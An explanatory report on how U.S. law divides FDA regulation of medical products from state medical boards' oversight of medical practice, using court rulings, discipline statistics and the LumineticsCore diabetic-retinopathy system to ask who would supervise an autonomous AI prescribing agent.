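# Who supervises an AI agent's conduct when U.S. law regulates medical products and medical practice separately

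## How U.S. law separates medical products from medical practice

U.S. law regulates medical products separately from the people who use them on patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, decides which drugs and devices a company may sell and for what purposes. The states decide who may practise medicine and are mostly responsible for regulating how physicians use those products. Each state has at least one medical board, which licenses physicians, or advises on licensing them, and handles complaints about their conduct.

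Product oversight governs what a company may sell and for what use. Regulators apply it to the product itself through approval, labelling, reporting and recall. Conduct oversight governs how someone acts in particular cases, and regulators apply it through licensing, complaint investigations and discipline. The two systems could operate in parallel for a long time because products such as scalpels and pills do not make decisions.

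Some products are now AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions toward a goal, such as issuing a prescription, rather than only giving advice. An autonomous agent acts without a human decision in each case, though people may review samples of its work or step in. Such an agent is a product that does a practitioner's job, and nobody has settled which authority, if any, supervises what it does once it is on the market.

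### The product side

Much of the federal system depends on the definition of a medical device. Under *Definitions; generally* in the U.S. Code, a device is an instrument, machine, implant or similar article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. It must not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in the body. Software can be a device. Products that work chemically are generally drugs, which have their own approval process.

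The most important words in the definition are "intended for use". A phone app that counts heartbeats to help joggers pace themselves is not a device, but much the same code becomes one if it is sold to detect irregular heart rhythms, because the seller is then offering it for diagnosis. Health Law Advisor, a blog by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, says the definition has survived since 1976 because it focuses on purpose rather than technology. Congress did amend it in 2016 to exempt some software, including certain programs that advise clinicians who can check the basis of the advice and need not rely mainly on it.

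How hard it is to bring a device to market depends on its risk and its novelty. The simplest products, such as tongue depressors, mostly need no review before sale. For devices of moderate risk the usual route is the 510(k), which takes its name from a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale: it has the same intended use, and any difference in technology raises no new kind of safety question. Often this takes no clinical trial. A device with no such predecessor, but with low or moderate risk, can go through De Novo review. There the FDA judges the device on its own evidence and sets controls for the whole type, and later makers can then use it as the comparison in their own 510(k) applications. Premarket approval is the most demanding route and covers the riskiest devices, such as replacement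 heart valves. The company must supply scientific evidence, normally from clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its stated use. (Strictly, the FDA "clears" a 510(k) device, "grants" a De Novo request and "approves" only under premarket approval. Most people call all of it approval.)

The FDA's powers continue after a device is sold. A manufacturer that learns its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury must report this to the agency, usually within 30 days. Hospitals also have reporting duties, while individual doctors may report but do not have to. Manufacturers usually recall dangerous devices voluntarily, but the FDA can order a recall if one does not. It can also act against a device as misbranded, including when its labelling is "false or misleading in any particular" (text of the Act hosted by LSU Law).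 These powers apply to the product and the firms that make and sell it. An FDA reviewer reading injury reports about an infusion pump looks for a fault in the pump or misleading instructions, but has no power to discipline a nurse who set the pump wrongly.

### The practice side

States were licensing doctors before the FDA existed. In 1882 West Virginia began requiring every physician to hold a diploma from a "reputable" medical college, to have practised in the state for the ten years before March 1881, or to pass an examination. A physician named Dent had practised in Newburg since 1876 and held a diploma from the American Medical Eclectic College of Cincinnati. The State Board of Health did not consider the college reputable and refused him a certificate. He practised without one, and a court fined him fifty dollars.

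In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction for practising medicine without a licence. It held that a state's power to provide for the general welfare, known as the police power, allows it to protect people from ignorant and incapable practitioners as well as from frauds. Justice Field wrote that anyone may need a doctor, but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill" that the doctor has, so patients must rely on the licence. He added that a state may impose further conditions as new treatments appear. His argument does not depend on the practitioner being human, although the Court had no reason to consider that question in 1889.

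Every state now has a medical practice act, which makes it an offence to perform certain activities, including diagnosing and prescribing, without a licence. Legally, these activities are the practice of medicine. Nurses, pharmacists and physician assistants have their own licences, each with a scope of practice that defines which clinical activities the licence allows and what supervision those activities require.

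A physician's licence generally takes a medical degree, a national examination in several stages, and supervised training after medical school. California wants 36 months of that training, according to the Medical Board of California's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025). The board that administers these rules has fifteen seats, eight for physicians and seven for members of the public, and gets most of its income from doctors' renewal fees. A licence is good only in the state that issued it, which is why 24 percent of physicians hold more than one, by the count in the *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024*. (FSMB is the Federation of State Medical Boards, the boards' national association.)

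### One prescription in both systems

Congress wrote the separation between regulating medical products and regulating medical practice into federal law in 1997, in section 396 of title 21, *Practice of medicine* in the U.S. Code (2024). Under that section, the FDA's governing statute does not "limit or interfere with" a practitioner's authority to use a legally sold device for any condition, as long as the practitioner and patient have a genuine professional relationship. The FDA keeps its existing authority to restrict a device's sale, distribution and labelling, for instance as a condition of approval, and the ban on promoting unapproved uses remains. Section 396 mentions only devices, but the FDA has long taken the same position on drugs. Courts still have to decide hard cases about where product regulation ends and medical practice begins.

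Off-label use, which means prescribing a product for something outside its approved labelling, is legal and common. For example, a doctor might prescribe propranolol to a violinist whose hands shake on stage. The FDA has approved the drug for high blood pressure, migraine prevention and several other conditions, but not for stage fright. The FDA reviewed the drug and its label, but it does not review the doctor's decision to prescribe it. If the manufacturer's sales staff promoted the drug to musicians for stage fright, the agency could act against the manufacturer. The state medical board would not object to the prescription merely because it is off-label, but would judge it by the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful clinician would have done with this patient.

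Suppose the violinist has asthma and the doctor never asked. Propranolol can tighten the airways, and its label warns against giving it to people with asthma. She has a severe attack and is hospitalized. The FDA may receive a report and will add it to the others, but the reaction is already on the label, so it doesn't indicate a faulty drug, and nothing has gone wrong on the product side.

On the practice side, she has grounds to complain to the medical board. Her complaint would be an ordinary one. The most common allegation boards receive is a departure from the standard of care, according to the FSMB's *Information For Consumers*, and prescribing the wrong medicine is among the usual examples. Boards depend heavily on complaints from the public. In California, the public filed 6,265 of the 9,707 complaints about physicians in the year to June 2025. The North Carolina Medical Society's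 *The NC Medical Board Wants to Demystify the Process* describes that state's board as "complaint-driven" and notes that about one in four patient complaints is closed at the first reading because it alleges nothing the board can act on.

If her complaint goes forward, staff obtain the medical records and a physician consultant reads them. If the consultant sees a problem, the case goes to an investigator, who can interview the doctor and may ask an expert in the same specialty for an opinion. In California, the Attorney General's office then prepares formal charges, which the board calls an accusation. The Oregon Medical Board's *Complaint and Investigation Process* describes a similar procedure in that state: a notice of proposed discipline, then a settlement or a hearing before an administrative law judge, a final order, and an appeal through the courts. A board can suspend a doctor at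 once if the danger to the public is immediate. Otherwise, the FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* explains, sanctions range from a reprimand through probation and restrictions, such as the loss of prescribing privileges, to suspension and revocation.

A disciplinary order also leaves a federal record. Since September 1990, boards have had to report such actions to the National Practitioner Data Bank, and hospitals and malpractice insurers report to it as well. *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a report by Oshel and Steinbrook for the consumer group Public Citizen, states that hospitals must check the Data Bank when a doctor joins the staff and at least every two years afterwards, but that patients cannot see a doctor's entry. According to the report, boards may check the Data Bank but federal law does not require them to, and in 2023,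 32 licensing boards had enrolled no physicians in the Data Bank's automatic alert service, which costs $2.50 per physician per year.

Hospitals and civil courts provide some of the oversight that the FDA and the boards do not. Before a doctor may treat patients in a hospital, the hospital verifies the doctor's licence, training and history (credentialing) and grants privileges for particular kinds of work. Colleagues review that work and can have the privileges cut back, often much sooner than a board could act. Employers also matter, since 74 percent of U.S. physicians are now employees, according to *Advancing Medical Regulation*, a message from the FSMB's leadership.

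The violinist can also sue for malpractice. She would have to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused her harm. If she won, she would receive money, but the judgment itself would not affect the doctor's licence. An insurer that pays on behalf of an individual practitioner must report the payment to the Data Bank. A settlement made only in the name of a clinic or company may not have to be reported.

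### How often boards discipline, and how fast

Conduct oversight does not always work smoothly. In California, which has more licensed physicians than any other state, the medical board received about 12,000 complaints about physicians in the year to June 2026, 24 percent more than the year before (Medical Board of California, *Enforcement Program Summary*, 2026). That year it revoked 40 licences and accepted the surrender of 90 more from doctors who faced or expected charges, which together ended about one in 1,200 of the roughly 155,000 licences then current. It put 124 doctors on probation and publicly reprimanded 118. It also issued 609 citations, but 569 of those were for failed audits of continuing education.

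In the year to June 2025, the Medical Board of California's complaint unit closed 7,584 complaints and sent 1,012 cases to investigators. *Board Enforcement Data* (2025) breaks down the closures by reason. The board had no jurisdiction in 1,586 of them, another 1,489 described no violation of the medical practice act, and 1,601 lacked sufficient evidence. Those reasons seem reasonable, but the board also closed 1,439 complaints because the complainant did not respond, which is more concerning. In January 2025 the board opened a unit that offers to interview people who complain about quality of care, and that unit had completed 1,331 interviews by the end of June 2026.

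Cases that passed through the Attorney General's office in the latest year took an average of 1,131 days, or just over three years, from complaint to outcome. Investigation took the longest, averaging 549 days in the unit with sworn investigators. The Attorney General's office then took about 99 days to file charges, and reaching a decision took another 349. The board can act sooner when it sees a pressing danger. In the year to June 2025, it obtained 56 orders that suspended or restricted a licence while a case was still open.

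Oshel and Steinbrook counted 1,196 serious disciplinary actions nationwide in 2023, down from 1,493 in 2019. They count an action as serious if it clearly affects the doctor's ability to practise, such as a revocation, suspension or restriction, so they leave out probation and reprimands. The national average for 2021 to 2023 was 0.81 serious actions a year per 1,000 licensed physicians. Ohio's rate was 1.82 and neighbouring Indiana's was 0.17. They see no reason to think that doctors behave eleven times worse in Ohio, and they conclude that many boards are dangerously lax.

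The ranking of states calls for some caution because it relies on what boards report to the Data Bank. Oshel and Steinbrook found no serious actions by Pennsylvania's main medical board in 2023, but the Pennsylvania Department of State lists 5 revocations and 17 suspensions by that board that year. A low score can therefore result from bad reporting as well as weak discipline. Medical Economics' *Report on state-level physician discipline may be misleading*, published in 2023, describes a different objection, made by the FSMB to the previous edition of the ranking. The FSMB's spokesman said that the count ignored milder steps, such as fines and letters of reprimand, which are "often enough to stop problem behaviors". He agreed with Public Citizen that boards need more money.

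Other figures in the same report are harder to explain away because they track individual doctors. By the end of 2023, insurers and other payers had reported five or more malpractice payments for each of 9,837 physicians, and 75 percent of those physicians had never had a licence action of any kind. A payment does not prove negligence, since insurers sometimes settle weak claims and surgeons attract more suits than most. But the Data Bank also lists 933 doctors whose peers had judged them an immediate threat to health or safety, and only 54.1 percent of them had ever had any licence action. Mild discipline that stays off the record might account for some of the others, but it seems a poor explanation for nearly half the group.

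The boards' workload is growing. North Carolina's board now opens over 70 percent more investigations a year than in 2020, while its number of licensees has grown from about 51,000 to just over 65,000, according to its *2025 NC Medical Board Annual Report* (2026). In California, the backlog at the unit that first handles complaints grew by 72 percent in a single year.

### The licensed person in between

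This division assumes that a licensed person stands between the product and the patient. The FDA can approve propranolol for some conditions without addressing stage fright because a doctor will decide whether to prescribe it for that use, and a medical board can take action against a doctor who decides badly. Section 396 protects a practitioner's authority, and the 2016 exemption for advisory software depends on a clinician who can check the advice. The FSMB followed the same pattern when it addressed AI in April 2024. Samuels, in *AI Is Creeping Into Every Aspect of Our Lives*, quotes its conclusion that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI".

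If an AI agent instead of a doctor prescribes the violinist's propranolol and fails to ask about asthma, the FDA can treat the omission as a defect, provided that the software counts as a device and someone reports the resulting asthma attack. Correcting the software can protect more people than disciplining one doctor, which protects only that doctor's patients, because an agent that misses asthma in her case will probably miss it in many others. But the FDA has no routine process for taking up one patient's complaint, reviewing her records and judging whether a careful clinician would have prescribed the drug.

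The board has that routine, but in this case it has no licensee to use it on and no licence to revoke. It might try to have the company that runs the agent charged with practising medicine without a licence, but that would either stop the company altogether or do nothing. Neither result would let the board supervise an agent that mostly does good work. Health Law Advisor points out that many corporations cannot lawfully practise medicine and so fall outside the boards' regulation, and that boards have neither the structure nor the mandate to review software. Speed would also be a problem, because by the end of a three-year case the developer might have released several newer versions since the one that made the mistake.

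The violinist could still sue the developer, which built the agent, or the deployer, which used it on patients. These may be the same company. A jury would have to compare the agent either to a careful doctor or to a well-made product, and it is not clear which standard the judge would tell the jury to use.

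## Court rulings on where a product ends and medical practice begins

Doctors, hospitals and laboratories that the FDA tries to regulate often argue that they are practising medicine, which is for the states to regulate. Federal courts have accepted this argument in some cases and rejected it in others. None of the main rulings involves AI, but lawyers will use the arguments in them in disputes over software that prescribes.

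### A ban on one use of a shock device

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts treats people with severe mental disabilities. Some of them bang their heads or bite themselves badly enough to cause brain injuries or blindness. The Center makes a device that gives patients a painful electric shock when they hurt themselves or attack someone, and uses it on about a fifth of its patients. No other facility in the country uses shocks for this purpose, though some practitioners use similar devices to help people stop smoking or drinking.

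Massachusetts already supervised the treatment patient by patient, which is far more oversight of conduct than a doctor normally faces. Practitioners had to certify that the treatment was suitable, a peer review committee and a human rights committee had to agree, and then a state court had to find it appropriate.

The FDA proposed a ban in 2016 and finalised it in 2020. It had found risks including burns, panic and post-traumatic stress, and only weak evidence that the shocks reduced the behaviour for long. The ban covered devices used to treat self-injury and aggression, but not those used to treat smoking. A smoker usually controls the device and can stop if the shocks hurt too much. The Center's patients often cannot switch the device off or tell anyone how it affects them.

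The Center and the families of some patients challenged the rule. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, struck it down by two votes to one in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021). The dispute was over the meaning of "legally marketed device" in section 396, which protects a practitioner's authority to use any such device for any condition. The FDA argued that once it bans a device for some use, the device is no longer legally marketed for that use. It added that the power to ban a device entirely must include the power to ban it for some uses. The Center replied that if a device is legal for any use, practitioners decide what else to use it for.

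The majority agreed with the Center. Because shock devices were still legal for smokers, they were legally marketed, and the FDA could not ban a single use. The judges thought the FDA's reading would let it avoid section 396 whenever it issued a ban. They also relied on the states' traditional role in regulating medicine. Choosing a treatment, they wrote, "is at the heart of the practice of medicine", and they would want an explicit statement from Congress before letting a federal agency make that choice.

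Chief Judge Srinivasan dissented. He pointed out that the FDA already regulates devices by use. For example, it classifies a machine that stimulates the brain through the skull as moderate-risk when the maker offers it for insomnia and as highest-risk when it is offered for depression. He also doubted that a narrow ban could intrude on the states more than the total ban that everyone agreed was lawful. This is a strong policy argument, because the majority left the FDA to choose between taking the device away from smokers and allowing its use on disabled patients. But Srinivasan conceded that the Center's reading of the statute was permissible. He would have upheld the ban by deferring to the agency, as courts then did when a statute was unclear.

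Congress amended the statute in December 2022. The amended text, published by GovInfo, allows the FDA to ban one or more intended uses of a device, and provides that the device "is not a legally marketed device" under section 396 when intended for a banned use. While the amendment was still a bill, FDA Law Blog's *Doctoring the Law* (2022) objected that it would let the FDA regulate medical practice, including off-label use. That is a fair description for any use the FDA bans, but the power is narrow. The FDA must find substantial deception, or an unreasonable and substantial risk, that labelling cannot correct, and it must complete a formal rulemaking. By 2021 it had banned devices only three times in 45 years, including this one.

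The FDA proposed the shock-device ban again in 2024. It missed its own deadline of the end of May 2026 for a final rule, according to *FDA Misses Own Deadline to Ban “Torture Devices” for Kids with Autism* (2026). The article appeared in Natural News, an unreliable outlet, and relayed a report by the campaign group Children's Health Defense.

### Stem cells prepared in the clinic

The Center was using a type of device that the FDA had allowed onto the market. Stem-cell clinics have gone further and argued that a substance the FDA never approved is outside the agency's authority because a doctor prepares it for their own patient.

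Two Colorado physicians, Centeno and Schultz, took bone marrow or joint fluid from a patient, multiplied the stem cells in a laboratory, added an antibiotic and injected the mixture back into the same patient. They promoted the procedure as an alternative to surgery for arthritis, fractures that would not heal and bulging spinal discs. The government sued in 2010, alleging that they were breaking federal rules on how drugs are made and labelled.

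The defendants argued that the FDA had no power over the procedure because Congress did not mean the drug law to intrude on the states' regulation of medicine, and Colorado's statute defines the practice of medicine broadly enough to include it. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *United States of America v. Regenerative Sciences, LLC* (2014). The judges found that the FDA was objecting to the mixture, which it considered unsafe, and not to how the doctors injected it. They also said the reach of a federal statute could not depend on each state's definition of medicine, because a state could then open "an enormous gap" in the law just by classifying the distribution of drugs by doctors as medical practice. They noted that the statute contains specific exemptions for doctors, which would be pointless if it did not otherwise cover them.

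The doctors also argued that there was no interstate commerce for Congress to regulate because everything happened inside Colorado. The court rejected that argument too, partly because the antibiotic had come from out of state, and upheld a permanent injunction against them.

A decade later the same argument came up in California, where it had succeeded at trial. Two physicians ran clinics in Beverly Hills and Rancho Mirage that removed patients' fat by liposuction, broke it down with enzymes and spun it into a concentrate containing stem cells. They had treated thousands of people with it, by injection, drip or inhalation, and advertised it for dozens of conditions, including Alzheimer's, asthma and cancer. One treatment typically cost $8,900, and a course of twelve cost $41,500. They also sold their cell-processing machine, the "Time Machine", to affiliated doctors for about $30,000.

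After a seven-day trial, the district judge ruled that the two were practising medicine, not manufacturing pharmaceuticals. Gonzalez (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Upholds FDA's Authority to Regulate Stem Cell Clinic Treatments*, calls that decision "a notable outlier" among rulings on such clinics. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, overturned it in *United States of America v. California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc* (2024), holding that the concentrate was a drug. The court reasoned that the statute covers "articles" intended to treat disease, that an article is a particular thing, and that the clinics' own advertising proved the intent.

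The doctors had warned of absurd results, such as a surgeon having to stop in the middle of a vein graft to label the vein as a drug. The judges answered that they should not narrow a statute because of imagined extreme cases, and that the FDA can adjust its requirements to fit the product. They also relied on an earlier case establishing that a physician can break federal product law while treating a patient, in which they had upheld the criminal prosecution of a doctor who reused single-use needle guides in biopsies.

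Finally, the doctors invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to act on matters of vast economic or political significance. The Ninth Circuit found that the doctrine did not apply, because the FDA had regulated therapies made from patients' own cells since at least 1993 and was not claiming authority over surgery in general.

FDA rules exempt a clinic from oversight when it removes tissue and puts it back into the same patient in the same operation. The doctors said that their one-day treatment qualified because they put back the same cells they had set out to remove. Two of the three judges disagreed because the doctors removed fat and put back something else. They reasoned that the FDA had meant the exemption for procedures about as risky as ordinary surgery, such as skin grafts, and that heavy processing adds risk. The third judge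 thought the rule was genuinely unclear and deferred to the FDA's reading of it. According to BioNews' *Unproven stem cell treatments*, the Supreme Court later declined to hear the clinics' appeal.

### Laboratory tests as services

The FDA lost the next major dispute, which concerned the diagnostic tests that many laboratories design and run only in-house. A hospital sends a blood sample, and the laboratory's staff analyse it by their own method and return a result. The laboratory never sells a test kit. According to the Congressional Research Service, most newborn screening and some genomic cancer tests work this way.

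For decades the FDA maintained that laboratory-developed tests were devices but mostly did not regulate them. As the laboratories' business grew, they began to compete with companies that need FDA clearance to sell test kits. In May 2024 the agency issued a rule to regulate the laboratories under device law. Two associations representing laboratories and their professionals sued in Texas. They argued that a laboratory test is a service because it is a method that trained people carry out, and that Congress had already passed a separate law for laboratories in 1988. The FDA answered that a test is a system of chemicals, instruments and software with a diagnostic purpose, and that it carries the same risks whoever puts it together.

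Judge Sean Jordan ruled for the laboratories on March 31, 2025, and vacated the rule, as Papagiannopoulos recounts in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. Jordan read the statute's list of instruments, machines and similar articles as describing physical things that a manufacturer sells. He considered laboratory professionals' work with those things a service, which Congress had assigned a different agency to supervise. The FDA chose not to appeal, according to *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) by AABB, a blood banking and transfusion medicine association that had joined a coalition against the rule. On September 19, 2025, the FDA restored the old wording of its regulation.

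Judge Jordan's ruling is hard to reconcile with the stem-cell cases. Those courts held that the FDA could regulate a product used within a medical procedure, whereas he treated laboratory testing as a service even though it involves chemicals and instruments. One possible distinction is that a stem-cell patient receives a substance in the knee, while a laboratory's customer receives information. Another is that the 1988 law covers laboratories' staff, procedures and quality control, so they remained under federal supervision even though the FDA lost.

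### Software that hospitals build for themselves

A hospital that trains a model on its own records and uses it on its own patients resembles a laboratory with an in-house test. Whether the FDA can regulate the hospital is an older dispute, and Health Law Advisor described the agency's position before the Texas ruling.

FDA regulations exempt licensed practitioners from registering as device manufacturers if they make or alter devices solely for their own practice. Guidance from September 2022 applied this exemption to apps. A doctor who builds a smartphone heart recorder is not a manufacturer if only the doctor and colleagues in the same group practice give it to patients, even if the group is a telehealth network. The doctor becomes a manufacturer by promoting the app to doctors outside the group. Telehealth networks can be very large, and the guidance did not specify a maximum size for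 a group practice.

According to Health Law Advisor, a physician who writes an algorithm for personal use should be safe from FDA regulation, but a hospital that employs engineers to write one probably is not. In its 2011 rules for software that stores and transfers data from medical devices, the FDA counted a hospital that developed its own as a manufacturer. Health Law Advisor also lists other areas where the FDA extended its oversight to health care providers: hospitals that clean and reuse single-use devices, pharmacies that mix drugs in bulk, stem-cell clinics and laboratory tests. The Texas ruling has since removed laboratory tests from that list. It also gives hospitals a new argument, that their model never leaves the building and their own professionals use it to deliver care.

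The argument has weak points. The Rotenberg Center also made devices for its own patients, and the FDA still regulated them as devices. The registration exemption may also support the argument less than it seems to. Health Law Advisor treats the exemption as reflecting a constitutional limit on the FDA, but the D.C. Circuit concluded that doctors need a similar exemption in the statute only because the law otherwise applies to them. On that view, a doctor who need not register may still have made a device.

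### A prescription that no clinician wrote

Suppose a company runs a prescribing agent on its own servers. A violinist describes her shaking hands, and the agent asks some questions, decides on propranolol and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. No clinician sees the prescription. The FDA has never reviewed the agent, and the company says prescribing is medical practice and therefore for the states to regulate.

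Under the stem-cell rulings, a court would look for a thing intended to treat disease. If it found one, it would not matter that using the thing is also medical practice. The company offers the agent for choosing treatments, so the intent is plain. Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, similarly told Payne (2026), in *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight*, that a product can be a medical device even if it is also used to practise medicine. A state's permission would not help the company either. Even Utah's director of AI policy, who manages a trial of AI prescription renewals, told Payne that the state's waiver has no bearing on federal law.

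These rulings offer the strongest support for federal power, but they do not fit an AI agent perfectly. The judges could separate the mixture from the injection and say that the FDA was regulating only the mixture. The agent's product is the decision itself, so to judge whether it works safely, the FDA would have to judge whether it prescribes well. A court might see that as regulating medical practice, which is what the clinics had objected to.

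*Rotenberg* stopped the FDA from overriding a choice of treatment, but the company can't rely on section 396. That section protects a "health care practitioner" who has a genuine relationship with a patient, and here there is no practitioner. If the agent is a device, it is also unapproved and therefore not legally marketed. The company can still use the decision's passage about the states, where the court demanded an explicit statement from Congress before a federal agency decides which treatments are appropriate.

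The decision would matter more if the FDA had cleared the agent to renew blood pressure prescriptions and a doctor set it to issue new ones for stage fright. The doctor would then be using a legal device off-label, which section 396 protects, unless a court held that a doctor who lets the agent decide is no longer the one prescribing. The FDA has been able to ban such a use since 2022, but its shock-device ban took almost four years from proposal to final rule.

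The company could use the Texas ruling to argue that it sells a service, not software. The violinist never receives a copy of the program, just as the hospital receives a result and not a test kit. But Judge Jordan was describing a professional service performed by trained people in laboratories that the federal government oversees, and without those people only a machine remains. Congress has also treated software as something that can be a device, since its 2016 exemption for certain advisory programs would otherwise have been unnecessary. Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, told Payne that the exemptions in the statute do not apply to autonomous AI.

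The service argument could also expose the company to a charge of unlicensed practice. If the company persuades a federal judge that it provides a prescribing service, the state medical board will want to know who holds the licence, and the company will already have made a good part of the board's case.

Under these precedents the FDA would probably win if it chose to regulate the agent, but none of them controls the question. In each case licensed or trained professionals did the work, so no judge had to rule on a product that makes the decision itself. The appeals court rulings bind only federal courts in Washington, D.C., and in nine western states, which do not include Utah. Judge Jordan's opinion binds no other judge, although the rule he vacated is no longer in effect anywhere. In June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop accepting an agency's reading of an unclear statute merely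 because it is reasonable, so the FDA would have to persuade a court that its reading is the best one.

The FDA would also have to choose to bring a case. When Payne asked in May 2026 whether AI doctor chatbots fall under federal regulation, the agency declined to comment. Payne reported that courts had not yet dealt extensively with whether such chatbots are devices. Robertson accused the FDA of giving companies "carte blanche". Nobody can easily force the agency to act, because the Supreme Court held in 1985 that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. In that case, prisoners on death row wanted the FDA to stop states from carrying out executions with drugs it had approved only for medical uses. A patient or a state could still sue and raise the question of whether a chatbot is a device.

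## LumineticsCore, a diagnostic system approved to work without a doctor

Digital Diagnostics, then called IDx, took LumineticsCore to the FDA on its own initiative, so no lawsuit was needed to establish that the software was a device. In April 2018 the agency authorised it for marketing through De novo review. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA had authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. This is the best case to start from for anyone who thinks product oversight is enough for autonomous medical AI.

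The software, first sold as IDx-DR, looks for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors can usually prevent blindness if they find the disease early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). IDx wanted to move the examination into the primary care clinics that these patients already visit.

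### What the system does

After four hours of training, a member of the clinic's staff who may never have photographed an eye before takes two pictures of each retina. One algorithm checks whether the four pictures are sharp, well exposed and of the right area. If they aren't, the staff member makes up to three attempts, then widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and makes up to three more. Once the pictures pass, separate detectors search them for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their findings into one answer for the patient. The analysis takes seconds. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the answer is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months.

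The system is intended only for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It reports only whether they have more than mild retinopathy, including swelling at the centre of the retina. A specialist examining the same eyes would also look for other conditions. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software referred only five of them. An ophthalmologist who ignored the sign in the other six might have to justify that decision. But IDx never offered the system for detecting glaucoma, so the product worked as intended.

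The system does little on its own besides read the pictures. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* describes this type of device as a "prescription software device", which means a licensed practitioner has to order its use. A specialist then examines everyone the system refers, so a false alarm leads to an extra visit, not straight to treatment.

### The trial in ten clinics

IDx paid for the trial and its founder, Abràmoff, led it, but the company could not alter the software while the trial ran. An outside firm locked the software beforehand and held the images and results until the end. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes, 819 of whom had results that could be fully analysed. Certified photographers also took wider, stereoscopic photographs of each patient's eyes and a scan of the retina's layers. Experts at a reading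 centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the software's results, and their grades served as the standard for judging its accuracy.

By that standard 198 people had more than mild disease, and the software caught 173 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom a test identifies, came to 87.2 percent after a small statistical adjustment. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom a test clears, was 90.7 percent. (The raw figure was 89.5 percent. Partway through, the researchers had started recruiting people with poor blood sugar control in order to find enough cases, and they corrected for this.)

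IDx had discussed its targets of 85 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity with the FDA in advance. Both results beat the targets, though sensitivity did so narrowly. To succeed, however, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent. With only 198 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 81.8 to 91.2 percent.

An almost identical version had reached 97 percent on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a stricter reference standard and partly to novices taking the photographs. This is a good reason to test medical AI where people will use it. They also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases by the same standard. The comparison is loose because those studies had different patients, but the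 software does not look like a poor substitute for a specialist.

Later results depend a good deal on how researchers treat patients without a usable picture. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compares the system with ophthalmologists' examinations of dilated eyes. The system's highest sensitivity was 94.4 percent, for severe disease, but only when the researchers excluded patients with no picture or an unreadable one. Every figure for sensitivity and specificity fell when they included those patients.

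### What the error rates mean for 1,000 patients

Suppose that 1,000 patients like those in the trial have readable pictures, and that 240 of them have more than mild disease. With the trial's sensitivity and specificity, the results would be:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to a specialist | 209 | 71 | 280 |
| Told to return in 12 months | 31 | 689 | 720 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

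Three in four of the people referred need to see a specialist. The software missed the disease in 31 of the 720 people sent home. Most of those 31 probably have a less advanced form, since in the trial the software caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed a threat to their sight. Fewer people would have the disease in a clinic that had not sought out high-risk patients. About 19 percent of the 500 people the trial recruited in the ordinary way had it. At that rate, for every thousand people tested, the software would miss about 25 who have the disease and send 75 to a specialist needlessly.

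The FDA accepted this error rate when it authorised the system, so a missed case alone does not show that the product is faulty. A medical board could review the error only if a doctor had made it.

The patient could still seek compensation, and IDx made that simpler by accepting liability for its system's diagnostic errors and carrying malpractice insurance, as a doctor would. FDA authorisation does not require this, so a less confident developer could use its contracts to leave the risk with the clinics. Under IDx's arrangement, the clinic is still responsible for its own mistakes, such as losing a referral or using the system on a patient the label does not cover.

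### Updates, recalls and injury reports

Software changes often, and a maker that alters a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review. IDx did this for version 2.3, which the FDA cleared in June 2022. Innolitics' *K213037* (2022), a consultancy's summary of the clearance, shows that the company tested the new version on data from the 2017 trial. Sensitivity was 87.69 percent and specificity 90.07 percent, close to the original results. Reusing the old images made the comparison between versions fair and inexpensive. But a developer who repeatedly tests software on the same images may end up fitting the software to them, and old images can't show how it performs with newer cameras or different patients.

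In December 2022, Congress created a faster way to get changes to a device authorised. A maker can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one and what result the new version must reach. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. A plan for LumineticsCore might cover retraining the software for another brand of camera, as long as sensitivity did not fall. Detecting glaucoma would be a new intended use, so it would require a new application.

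When a device fails in use, the FDA relies mostly on recalls and injury reports. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they mostly affected devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation. A trial like the one IDx ran might have caught many of these faults earlier.

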